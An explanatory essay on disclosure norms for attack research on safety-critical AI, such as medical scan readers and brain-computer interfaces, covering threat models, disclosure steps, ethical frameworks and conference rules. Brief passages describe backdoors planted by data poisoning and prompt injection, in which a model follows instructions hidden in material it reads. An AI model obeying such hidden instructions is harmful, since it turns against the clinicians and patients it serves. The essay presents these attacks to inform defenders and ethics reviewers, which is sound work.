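# Responsible disclosure norms for security research on safety-critical AI

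## Attack papers, threat models and disclosure: the basics

Security researchers study how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. They publish much of this work as attack papers, whose main contribution is a way to make a system fail or leak information. Before publishing, they have to decide what to reveal, when, and whom to tell first. In software security, researchers usually tell those who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, though many people still call it responsible disclosure. Companies and researchers developed it over some thirty years, mostly for mistakes in ordinary code, and are now trying to apply it to AI, including AI that reads medical scans or interprets brain signals.

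An AI system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill someone. This depends more on how the system is used than on the model. An image classifier that looks for bleeding on brain scans can hurt someone when it is wrong, even if a similar classifier would be harmless sorting holiday photographs. Another safety-critical system is the decoder in a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads or stimulates neural activity and links it to a computer. The decoder turns recorded signals into commands, such as those that move a cursor or a prosthetic arm.

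Researchers publish attacks so that defenders can test their own systems and decide what to fix first, other researchers can reproduce the result or build a defence, and customers can learn things that a vendor might have preferred to keep quiet. Publishing can also help a researcher's career. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, note that security researchers gain considerable prestige from finding a flaw and seeing it through coordinated disclosure.

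An attack paper has to teach something more general than the flaw it found, often about a whole class of systems. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, mohannadcse describes reviewing 20 submissions to a leading security conference, two of which were accepted. Many of the others had uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities but read like technical write-ups. The need for generality complicates disclosure because a class of systems rarely has a single vendor to notify.

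### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) characterises attackers by their knowledge, capabilities and goals. Listing their access separately is also useful.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts attackers' goals into privacy (information leaks), integrity (the output is wrong) and availability (nobody can use the system). A missed tumour, for example, is an integrity failure. The attacker may want one particular patient's scan to come back clean, or may only want the tool to become unreliable. Targeting one patient's scan usually takes much finer control.

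The attacker's knowledge covers the model's design, internal parameters and training data. A white-box attacker knows all of these and can calculate which small change to an image will do the most damage. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and watch outputs (*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, 2025), and must infer the model's behaviour from its answers. A grey-box attacker has only part of the knowledge that a white-box attacker has.

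Capability is what the attacker can change and how much of it, such as a few pixels, a whole image, or one training record in a thousand. Access is how the attacker reaches the system, such as through a public website, a hospital's internal network, or a radio link to an implant.

These parts have to fit together. An attacker who can rewrite files on the hospital's image server could swap one patient's X-ray for another's, and has little need for carefully calculated pixel changes. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes a test in which Marines got past an AI system monitoring camera footage by getting into a large box. A threat model is proportionate when its assumptions match the deployed system and the strength of the paper's claims. Much of the argument over attack papers is about whether they meet that standard.

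### The main types of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The attack happens while the model is in use and leaves the model unchanged. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. Cattell and Ghosh point out that adversarial examples often stop working after JPEG compression or simple blurring, so an attack that works on a laboratory file may fail once other software has processed the image.

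In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a poisoner needs no knowledge of the model's internals, only of the material its developers might train on, and the damage persists because it becomes part of the model. One variety is the backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss a backdoor because test data will seldom contain the trigger.

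In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or a referral letter, and the model follows them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* distinguishes this from jailbreaking by who carries it out. A jailbreaker is the model's own user, trying to get round its restrictions, whereas a prompt injection comes from a third party. In a clinic, the victim would be a doctor or patient who typed nothing unusual.

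Privacy attacks extract information from a model that otherwise works as intended. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the developers trained the model only on patients with one disease, finding that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Model inversion reconstructs training data, for example recognisable faces from a facial recognition system. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model through repeated queries, which mainly harms its owner.

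Authors use these labels differently. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* lists poisoning as an attack on availability, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* puts it under integrity. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has published a taxonomy with common definitions, arranged by the stage of attack and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Until everyone uses it, an attack's threat model is a better guide to what the attack does than its name.

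### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The international standard for vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, is written for vendors (ISO, 2018). It covers receiving reports and publishing information about remedies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between those two steps. ISO confirmed 29147 in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) gives a working description of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity bodies. A typical case runs as follows.

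1. Discovery. A researcher finds a flaw and does only as much as it takes to confirm that the flaw is there.
2. Private report. The researcher contacts the vendor, or a coordinator: a body, such as CISA, that passes reports between finders and affected organisations. A good report explains the flaw, assesses its impact and includes a minimal proof of concept, which is a working demonstration, often code, that the attack succeeds. CISA suggests that vendors respond within two to three business days.
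3. Confirmation. The vendor checks the report and judges how serious the flaw is. It should not assume that customers have already set up the protections it recommends.
4. Fix. The vendor develops and tests a patch, or a stopgap such as a configuration change, and ideally lets the researcher check it. Its developers should also look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere.
5. Identifier. The flaw receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that everybody can refer to the same flaw by the same name. Authorised organisations, including many vendors, issue these numbers.
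6. Advisory. The vendor prepares a notice with the affected products and versions, the cause, the severity and the remedy. It credits the researcher if the researcher agrees.
7. Publication. The vendor, the researcher and any coordinator go public on a date that they have settled between them.

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), adds deployment as a final phase. Publication tells attackers about a vulnerability that stays open until someone installs the fix.

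An embargo is the agreed period of secrecy before a flaw is published. It gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, but a longer embargo is not always safer. CISA warns that malicious actors may find the flaw independently in the meantime, and that a leak is more likely when many people know about it. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, if a vendor is unresponsive, the agency may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, whether or not a patch exists.

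A researcher who reports a flaw also gives the vendor evidence that they probed its product, which in some countries could lead to a lawsuit. For this reason, CISA recommends that vendors offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A law can provide the same protection. On online services, safe harbour may also protect researchers from account bans.

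### Full disclosure, silence and the word "responsible"

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, typically with a proof of concept, and gives the vendor little or no warning. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* presents the case for it, which is that customers learn the full extent of the problem and can demand action, and other researchers can confirm the finding. But attackers learn of the flaw at the same time as defenders and often move faster. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security firm Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only widely exploited flaws, so it does not describe the average flaw.

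At the other extreme, those who know about a flaw tell no one. Vendors may want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders hope that no one else will notice the flaw. CERT/CC observes that data on the results of this secrecy are hard to come by, because the flaws stay hidden. Limited disclosure is a middle course in which the finder warns the public but withholds the proof of concept and other technical details to slow attackers down. Researchers who publish attack papers can similarly withhold artifacts, which are the code, data or other material that a reader needs to check the results.

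The dispute over the word "responsible" is partly about tone. Finders who publish early dislike being told that this was irresponsible, particularly by the company that shipped the flaw. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris argued for dropping the term as too subjective and quoted the security executive Chris Wysopal calling it "too loaded". The ISO standard had already dropped "Responsible" from its title. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* similarly objects that the word draws attention to good and bad and away from solving the problem.

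Microsoft's switch from "responsible" to "coordinated" disclosure changed some of the substance as well as the name. As Microsoft described the older usage, most vendors took "responsible" to mean that the finder told only the vendor until a patch came out, however long that took. Microsoft's new version allowed publication before a patch if attacks had begun. CERT/CC treats the two terms as synonyms and under either one accepts that a finder may publish when the proposed deadline passes. "Responsible disclosure" can therefore mean staying silent until a patch is released or only until a fixed deadline, so it is worth checking which one a policy means.

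### How a paper passes through a security conference

Security researchers publish much of their leading work at conferences. The four most prominent are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. The process for the first round of USENIX Security 2027 is typical. Authors had to register a title and abstract by 18 August 2026, submit the paper by 25 August and upload artifacts by 28 August. The chairs can reject a paper without review if it breaks the rules or falls outside the conference's scope. Reviewers, who do not know the authors' names, read the rest. USENIX scheduled early rejections for 6 October, authors' rebuttals to the reviews for 5 to 12 November, and decisions for 3 December. A paper may be accepted, rejected, or accepted on condition that a "shepherd" from the committee approves certain changes.

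In its 2026 call for papers, USENIX told authors working on machine learning security to supply a threat model covering the attackers, the exposed parts of the system, and how general and practical the attack is. Reviewers then judge whether the threat model is believable, and authors can use the rebuttal to defend an assumption that looks far-fetched. IEEE S&P attaches a short public review to each accepted paper listing the committee's remaining concerns, so readers may see doubts about realism that did not prevent its acceptance.

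Three of the four conferences have their own research ethics committee, separate from any university review board, to examine submissions flagged for ethical concerns. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed people who had chaired such committees. After a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and put questions to the authors through the submission system. The committee can only make a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. At CCS, the fourth conference, the chairs of the subject tracks examine flagged papers instead.

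Disclosure does not fit this timetable well. USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, and may reject a paper if its authors have not done so by submission and give no convincing reason for the delay. Reviewers must keep submissions confidential, but authors may post a preprint during review, so confidential review does not guarantee that a flaw stays secret. If authors need more time after a paper is accepted, they can ask USENIX to delay publication. USENIX will hold a paper from the August 2026 round until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027, almost a year after submission and far beyond CISA's 45 days.

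### When the flaw is in a trained model

The seven steps assume a mistake in code that a programmer can find and correct. Cattell and Ghosh explain why the steps fit trained models badly, starting with confirmation. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so one misread scan proves little. A report becomes useful when it describes a reliable way to cause misreadings, but even then the effect is probabilistic, and there is no clear boundary between a working system and a compromised one.

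The fix is harder too, because a developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or narrow its intended use. Retraining can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the attack, so the developer of a medical product would need to test the whole product again. Cattell and Ghosh add that some weaknesses may have no solution with current technology.

Identifiers are hard to assign to flaws in AI models because many models run as online services whose users cannot see which version they have, and once the operator changes the model, nobody outside can reproduce the flaw. In 2024 Cattell and Ghosh listed just two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. They proposed a separate procedure for models, "coordinated flaw disclosure", with an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid.

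Attacks also transfer between models. An adversarial example computed against one model will often fool another that does the same job, because the two have learned similar patterns. Cattell and Ghosh describe such design failures as common to all models of a similar type. A weakness in one company's scan reader may therefore also exist in competitors' products, including some the researcher has never heard of. USENIX suggests going through a coordinator when a flaw is widespread. This helps the researcher find the right people to tell, but it also means more people have to keep the flaw secret.

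### When the product is a medical device

Medical devices can remain unpatched for some time after a fix exists. The manufacturer has to show that the updated device is still safe, which can involve a regulator, and hospitals have to test the update and find a time to install it on equipment in daily use. CISA, whose programme covers medical devices, may arrange for users to have time to obtain, test and apply a remedy before publication, and it can change the publication date for reasons that include public health and safety. Cattell and Ghosh note that the US Food and Drug Administration also includes coordinated disclosure in its guidance for device makers, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a device on the US market should at least have somewhere to report it.

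A public warning helps patients only if they can act on it, and they have fewer options than software users. An advisory about a web browser can tell people to use a different one until the patch arrives. A person whose implant controls seizures or restores speech cannot stop using it for six weeks, and replacing it may mean surgery.

Disclosure is hardest when a device's manufacturer no longer exists to receive a report or write a patch. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues (2023), in which researchers find a vulnerability in an implant that many patients have and whose maker is out of business. Lent and colleagues write that when a flaw has no obvious route for coordination and attackers are likely to exploit it once it is public, a finder may choose to tell only an emergency response team or a trusted professional group.

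## Ethical arguments for publishing, delaying or withholding an attack

Whether a researcher should publish an attack depends largely on what would happen if they didn't. If criminals are about to find the same flaw, withholding the attack mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. If nobody else is likely to find the flaw for years and the manufacturer needs six months to fix it, publishing today endangers patients for little gain. Many arguments about disclosure depend on facts like these, but people also disagree about what researchers owe patients regardless of the consequences.

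### The case for publishing

One argument for publishing an attack is that defenders need to know about it to guard against it. A hospital that learns how easily someone could fool its scan reader can have a radiologist check every result, even before the vendor has a fix. This assumes that defenders can and will act usefully on the information in time. They may not, because they are already busy with alerts, incidents and maintenance, as Lent and colleagues point out.

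Publication also pressures vendors to fix flaws. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, imagine a company that does not care about security and would sue to stop researchers from publishing. Telling this company first would be the worst choice for its users, because it would silence the researchers and leave the flaw in place. In another version, the company would still sue but would start work on a patch at once, so a private report would help users while exposing the researchers to a lawsuit. In a real case, a lawsuit kept a paper out of USENIX Security in 2013 and delayed its publication until 2015. Pressure does not help when the vendor cannot fix the flaw.

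Publishing an attack lets other researchers check whether it works outside the laboratory. This matters because hospitals have limited money for security, and an attack that works only under laboratory conditions could divert that money from more ordinary problems. But the details researchers need to check an attack also let criminals repeat it.

Supporters of publication often add that secrecy is a poor defence. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have rejected security through obscurity, which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. They hold that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) similarly argues that confidence in a system should come from its withstanding rigorous scrutiny. This is a good rule for designing a system, but it does not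 settle what to do about a badly designed one that thousands of people already depend on, where a few months of obscurity may give developers enough time to release a fix.

People outside computing can see disclosure differently. Kohno and colleagues mention the computer scientist Matt Blaze, who encountered this after publishing weaknesses in physical locks. Like locks, implants are slow and expensive to replace.

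### The case for delay or silence

An attack paper can give attackers a method that they would otherwise have had to work out for themselves. How much this helps them depends on the threat model. A white-box attack on a model that only the manufacturer can inspect is of little use to a criminal, but an attack that works by radio from across a waiting room is much more useful. A more realistic attack therefore strengthens the case for accepting a paper at a conference but weakens the case for publishing it straight away. Authors should expect questions if they tell reviewers that an attack is a serious threat but tell the ethics committee that nobody could carry it out.

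The argument for delaying publication is strongest when a fix is on its way. If no fix will ever exist, a researcher who waits until patients are safe would never publish. Some researchers avoid the problem by not doing the study, which Lent and colleagues list among the usual ways of limiting harm.

Disclosure can also harm patients without any attack. People who read that hackers could reach an implant may have theirs removed, refuse one they need, or live with constant worry. This concern came up in a public dispute over pacemaker flaws in 2016. How many patients would react badly is an empirical question, and a careful announcement prepared with doctors should reduce the number.

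### Whether someone else will find the flaw

Independent rediscovery happens when a second person finds a flaw without having heard about it from the first. If rediscovery is unlikely, keeping the flaw secret may protect people for years.

Before AI tools became good at finding flaws, estimates of how often different people independently find the same flaw were usually low. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, cites earlier figures of 1% to 9%, along with research suggesting that the true rate was higher. The study also found that the rate differed significantly between types of flaw, so an average is a poor guide to any one case. Data of this kind come from people who report the flaws they find. Since attackers don't, nobody knows how many of them found the same flaws.

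AI has made rediscovery much more common in at least some software. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as greg k-h (2026), wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* describes new kernel documentation in which the developer Willy Tarreau asks people to treat AI-assisted findings as public, because several researchers tend to find them at once, often on the same day. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, concludes more generally that embargoes matter much less than they did, since attackers can ask their own language models the same question.

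That conclusion may not hold for medical devices. Linux is open source, so anyone can search its code with an AI model. An implant's software is usually secret and the implant is hard to obtain, so rediscovery is probably less likely, though AI tools that analyse compiled software may narrow the gap. For an AI model that reads scans, the likelihood of rediscovery depends on the attack. Many attacks on image classifiers follow published methods, and the next person to try a standard method on the same product will probably get a similar result. A flaw that took a year of reverse engineering to find may stay secret for longer.

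The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* asks people to report a flaw privately unless it is already public or trivial to discover, for example with a widely available scanning tool. The same test would suit medical AI.

### How long a fix takes

The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on how long the secret has to last as well as how likely rediscovery is. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody else finds the flaw. The chance that it is still secret after three months is 0.98³, or about 94%, and after two years it is about 62%. If the monthly chance is 20%, the figures are 51% and less than 1%. These rates are made up, but they show that a three-month embargo can be sensible for one flaw and have only about an even chance of holding for another. They also show that a device that takes two years to fix needs some other protection if rediscovery is at all likely.

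Some companies have responded to AI by shortening their disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws, and to 45 for the rest. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman objects that AI has greatly reduced the effort of finding flaws without reducing the effort of patching them as much, and that shorter embargoes do not fix this. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) makes a similar point with a mathematical model that treats repairs as a queue. Once usable reports arrive faster than an organisation can deal with them, the backlog grows, and finding more flaws may no longer make anyone safer.

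Dahlman's objection is especially strong for medical devices because fixes reach them slowly. A 30-day deadline might hurry a negligent manufacturer, but it can do little for a careful one that needs six months, and patients bear the risk between publication and the fix. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI should not displace a human-run process that depends on trust.

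Patients are worst off when the fix is slow and someone else is likely to find the same flaw. An early warning then makes sense if patients or their hospital can protect themselves until the fix arrives, for example by switching off a remote connection.

### The implant whose maker has gone out of business

In a thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues, researchers find a flaw in a wireless implant whose maker has closed. Nobody can update the software, and there is no stopgap. Existing patients depend on the device, which adds ten years to a person's life, and new patients are still receiving it. Nobody would exploit the flaw, even after publication, and the field has nothing to learn from it. Telling any large group, such as all the doctors who treat the condition, would eventually mean telling everybody. The researchers must therefore either inform the government, the healthcare industry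 and the public, or inform no one.

The case is artificial, but it has a real background. Kohno co-wrote a 2008 study that reported vulnerabilities in an actual wireless implant.

Kohno and colleagues use utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism that judges an action by its effects on people's well-being. If the researchers disclose the flaw, some patients will remove or refuse the implant and lose ten years of life, while others will keep it and live in fear of an attack that never comes. Disclosure prevents no attacks, so it has no benefit to offset these harms, and on this view the researchers should stay silent. The conclusion is the same whether well-being means health, happiness or getting what one prefers, though the last requires assuming that most patients would rather not know.

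The rights-based (deontological) analysis starts from what the researchers owe each patient. Patients have a right to informed consent and to make decisions about their own bodies. They cannot exercise these rights if the researchers hide a flaw from them, much as people cannot properly decide whether to take a medicine without the warnings they are entitled to. On this view, the researchers should disclose the flaw even if most patients would have preferred not to hear about it.

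Kohno and colleagues endorse neither answer, and they warn against choosing an outcome first and then looking for a framework to justify it.

Both analyses are open to challenge. Informed consent normally concerns risks, and this flaw is assumed to carry none, so it is unclear what the patient needs to be told. A defender of disclosure could reply that patients should judge for themselves what matters to them. The utilitarian analysis covers only a single decision and omits the effects of a general policy. If researchers routinely hid flaws in implants, patients would probably find out eventually and might then distrust good devices.

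Most of the utilitarian answer assumes that no attack will happen, but relaxing that assumption changes the answer less than one might expect. If a patient would live another 30 years without the implant and 40 with it, removal would shorten the patient's life by 10 years, and a fatal attack in the near future would shorten it by 40. Removal therefore lengthens the patient's expected life only if the chance of such an attack is above one in four, and the risks of surgery raise that threshold. If removal is patients' only option, even a fairly serious risk of attack may not justify a warning on utilitarian grounds.

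If another company made a comparable implant, the utilitarian answer would change completely for new patients. They could choose the safer device and lose little by it, so even a small risk would be a good reason to tell them. The answer could also change if other manufacturers learned something from publication, or if most patients turned out to want to know.

None of this affects the rights-based answer much. Evidence that disclosure would lead to more attacks could change it, because the researchers would then have to weigh one patient's right to know against another's right not to be harmed. Both analyses also depend partly on whether attackers already know about the flaw or could discover it themselves. If they already know, publication helps them less, although Kohno and colleagues note that attackers might feel more comfortable using a flaw once it is public.

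The dilemma disappears if the manufacturer is still in business and willing to act, since both frameworks then favour telling the manufacturer first. It might also disappear if the manufacturer had placed its source code in escrow with a third party, who could release it for patching after the company closed. In practice, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration might take over the decision, and could work with healthcare providers on how to disclose the vulnerability.

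The utilitarian and rights-based frameworks also disagree about what a committee member should do after reading a confidential submission that describes a serious flaw in their own employer's product. A utilitarian would warn the employer, because this could protect millions of users. Under the rights-based framework, the reviewer should keep the promise of confidentiality, because peer review could not work if reviewers broke it whenever they saw a good reason. A rule like USENIX's, which expects authors to have told the vendor by submission, should prevent most such cases, but it exposes authors to lawsuits from vendors.

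### Releasing part of an attack

In practice, researchers can usually release some of what they know. The simplest compromise is to publish the finding without the attack code. Tarreau takes this approach in his kernel documentation, where he asks reporters to mention that they have a working demonstration and to supply it privately if a maintainer wants it. Withholding the code protects users from attackers who lack the skill or patience to rebuild the attack.

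The protection is weaker than it was. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before a public patch was available, working from only a rough idea of what it concerned, which is far less information than a full paper contains.

When researchers withhold an attack's code, how much readers lose depends on the kind of result. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a complete attack on a cipher is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Subtler improvements may need a formal proof, and experts to check that the proof is of the right statement. So withholding code removes the easiest test in the case where it would be most convincing. Attacks on trained models are hard to check for another reason, which is that they often succeed only some of the time. A reader who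 rebuilds one from the paper and gets a worse result cannot easily tell whether the claim was wrong or the paper omitted a setting.

Giving the code only to vetted people preserves some independent checking while keeping the code from most attackers. But somebody has to choose those people, and a researcher without the right connections may never see the evidence. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure plan, under which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That seems sensible for getting the flaw fixed, but for checking a scientific claim it would be better to include people with no stake in the product. Cryptographers have set up something similar, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which will review results that AI systems discover, according to *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026).

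Researchers can also leave out the product's name. This spares its users some alarm and means attackers have to work out which product has the flaw. Other researchers can still test the method on similar systems, but they cannot confirm that the original product had the flaw. Doctors cannot tell whether their own patients are affected, and people may suspect every manufacturer. The product is also easier to identify when there are only a few on the market.

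Delay is the form of withholding that harms reproducibility least, provided that it ends. Once the embargo is over, researchers can release everything and complete the scientific record. Until then, other groups may build on a result they cannot check, or waste months repeating it. Researchers who want to withhold something therefore do better to set a release date than to leave it open.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

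A recent dispute over cryptography raised many of the same questions. Anthropic and OpenAI were each trying out models that they had not yet released when their researchers, working independently, discovered weaknesses in part of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and that there was no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They named no algorithms and declined to publish their methods or exact discovery dates, but they recommended moving quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule.

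Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so delaying publication would not have protected any users.

In December, the two deciding facts supported different choices. A replacement exists but takes a long time to install, which is a good reason to withhold the method. But two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will too, so the method may not stay secret until the migration is finished. Withholding it also cannot protect everything. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to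 decrypt later.

Goldwasser's article came out the day before the joint statement, which cites it. Goldwasser supports holding back details while people assess a discovery and protect their systems, but opposes slowing the research itself, arguing that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. The article also calls for more cryptography, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Accounts differ on whether anyone did slow the research. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI cryptography work and wanted a "first look" at future findings. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes claims that it asked for a pause.

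Soghoian mainly worries about the harm of saying so little. Experts had to guess which algorithms had failed, and the people who knew had, as Soghoian understands it, promised to keep quiet. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed and disruptive migration. The warnings did cause some alarm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to make sense of them.

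Anthropic had published a different cryptographic result on 30 November, a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Within days, outside cryptographers had judged it interesting but no threat to systems in use. They could not assess the withheld findings because they could not read them. Naming the affected algorithms would have ended much of the guessing, but if AI agents can find a flaw from a rumour, it might also have given attackers a useful start.

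## What conferences and journals require of attack papers

Conferences and journals have different written rules on how soon authors must tell the vendor about an attack, whether the attack has to be realistic, and whether the attack code can stay private. In 2026, USENIX Security had the most detailed rules of the four leading security conferences, and it has relaxed some of them for 2027.

### The ethics appendix at USENIX Security

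For its 2026 conference, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. The appendix had to contain a stakeholder analysis, which considers everyone the research might affect, unless the authors justified using another method. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.

In a stakeholder analysis, the authors first list the stakeholders, including companies, society at large and the research team. They then describe how the work could harm each of them, during the research and after publication. Harm includes tangible losses, such as money, and violations of rights that cause no tangible loss, such as studying people's private data against their wishes. Next, they explain what they did to reduce these harms and which remain. Finally, they defend the decision to do the research and, separately, the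 decision to publish it.

Suppose a team finds a way to make a commercial tool miss bleeding on brain scans. The stakeholders would include patients, the radiologists who rely on the tool, the hospitals and the manufacturer. If the attack transfers to other products, patients whose hospitals use a competitor's tool would be stakeholders too. The research itself might harm none of them if the team worked on its own copy of the tool and had permission to use the scans. Publication is the riskier step, so most of the appendix would have to cover the period before a fix reaches hospitals.

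USENIX also warned authors that approval from a university review board is not enough, because these boards may know little about security research. Authors also cannot rely on an earlier paper having done something similar, since circumstances and technology may have changed. If the utilitarian and rights-based analyses conflict, authors should explain how they chose between them. They also have to accept that the most ethical choice is sometimes to leave finished work unpublished. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write up how others could avoid it.

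Experiments on someone else's live system need their own justification. Authors have to consider the cost to the provider and the risk to its other users, and look for ways to scale the experiment down. This would apply, for example, to a team that sends altered scans to a diagnostic service while hospitals are using it. If the experiment breaks the service's terms, the authors should at least have assessed the risks first. In 2025, USENIX wanted the justification to appear in the paper, but in 2026 it accepted that some authors would prefer to leave out the details.

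*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) offers help in meeting the requirement. It suggests that ethical discussion in security research often falls short because authors don't know what their work might lead to.

For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional but still strongly encourages one. It expects studies that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can ask for more information, so anyone submitting an attack on a medical device would be unwise to skip the appendix. The change probably matters most for authors who don't realise that their work raises an ethical question, because they no longer have to look for one.

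### The four-part threat model

For 2027, USENIX has kept its threat-model requirement for papers on machine learning security. Authors must state the attackers, the threat surfaces (the exposed parts of the system), and how general and practical the attack is.

In the brain-scan example, the attacker might be a hospital employee, and the threat surfaces might include the image archive as well as the model. The team could show that the attack generalizes by testing it on several models. To show that it is practical, they would need to explain how an employee could alter a scan unnoticed before the tool reads it.

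These four points do not include the attacker's knowledge or goals as separate items, so authors could cover all four without making clear that their attack needs white-box access. USENIX also sets no minimum for practicality. Authors who admit that their attack would be very hard to carry out have met the requirement, and reviewers decide whether the paper is still worth publishing.

Generality and practicality can conflict. An attack tuned to one hospital's equipment may be highly practical there but useless elsewhere, while one that works on ten public research models is more general but may not work on anything a hospital uses.

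ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 sets stricter rules. Papers in the machine-learning security track must cover the same four points and also assume "plausible threat models that could occur in practice". CCS explicitly rules out unrealistic assumptions and unlikely scenarios. As an example of generality, it suggests showing that an attack works across model architectures or families. It also asks for an evaluation that matches the threat model, which should catch papers that describe a threat from outsiders but test only an attack with white-box access. Authors who think their paper needs no threat model must explain why.

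Of the four conferences, CCS comes closest to requiring a proportionate threat model, but it doesn't define "plausible". Reviewers can reasonably disagree about what qualifies, particularly for a new kind of implant that no criminal has yet had a reason to attack.

The 2027 calls for the other two conferences have no separate realism rule for attacks on machine learning. IEEE S&P asks for a convincing case that a theoretical paper's results matter in practice. NDSS looks for a clear relation to real systems, networks and applications, and a sub-committee can filter out papers of doubtful fit before review. These rules are mainly about a paper's subject, so an attack on a real brain-computer interface would probably satisfy both, even if it assumed access that no outsider could get.

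### When authors must tell the vendor

Under USENIX's 2026 rule, authors must report a flaw when they discover it. Those who want an exception must argue that the delay is best for users or for people in general, for example because it protects their wellbeing or rights. Wanting to keep a result from rival research groups would presumably not count. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened as a result.

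In 2025, USENIX could send a paper that broke this rule back for revision instead of rejecting it. It then abolished major revisions, and rejection is the only penalty in its 2026 guidelines. USENIX expected every author to read those guidelines in full in 2026, but for 2027 it encourages authors to consult them.

IEEE S&P strongly recommends that authors tell vendors before submission but requires it only by the rebuttal deadline. Authors who have not told the vendor by submission must explain why in the paper and describe their plans. The chairs can allow more time in exceptional situations. S&P has no conditional acceptance, so reviewers may treat a failure to disclose as a reason to reject the paper.

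S&P also tells authors to leave out full CVE identifiers, because these could reveal the authors' identities to reviewers. This makes it harder for reviewers to check the authors' account of the disclosure.

The other two conferences set no deadline of their own. NDSS asks authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to at least discuss their plan for responsible disclosure, but does not specify which meaning of the term it intends. ACM CCS mentions responsible disclosure as one way to reduce harm and refers authors to USENIX's 2026 ethics policy for details.

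None of the four conferences requires a flaw to be fixed before it accepts a paper, so a team could tell the manufacturer on time and still publish while hospitals are running the vulnerable version. S&P generally expects researchers to avoid gratuitous harm to users and to protect them where possible. But it publishes papers as soon as it has the final version, which is due within a month of acceptance. A device manufacturer that first hears of a flaw at the rebuttal deadline may therefore have little time to respond.

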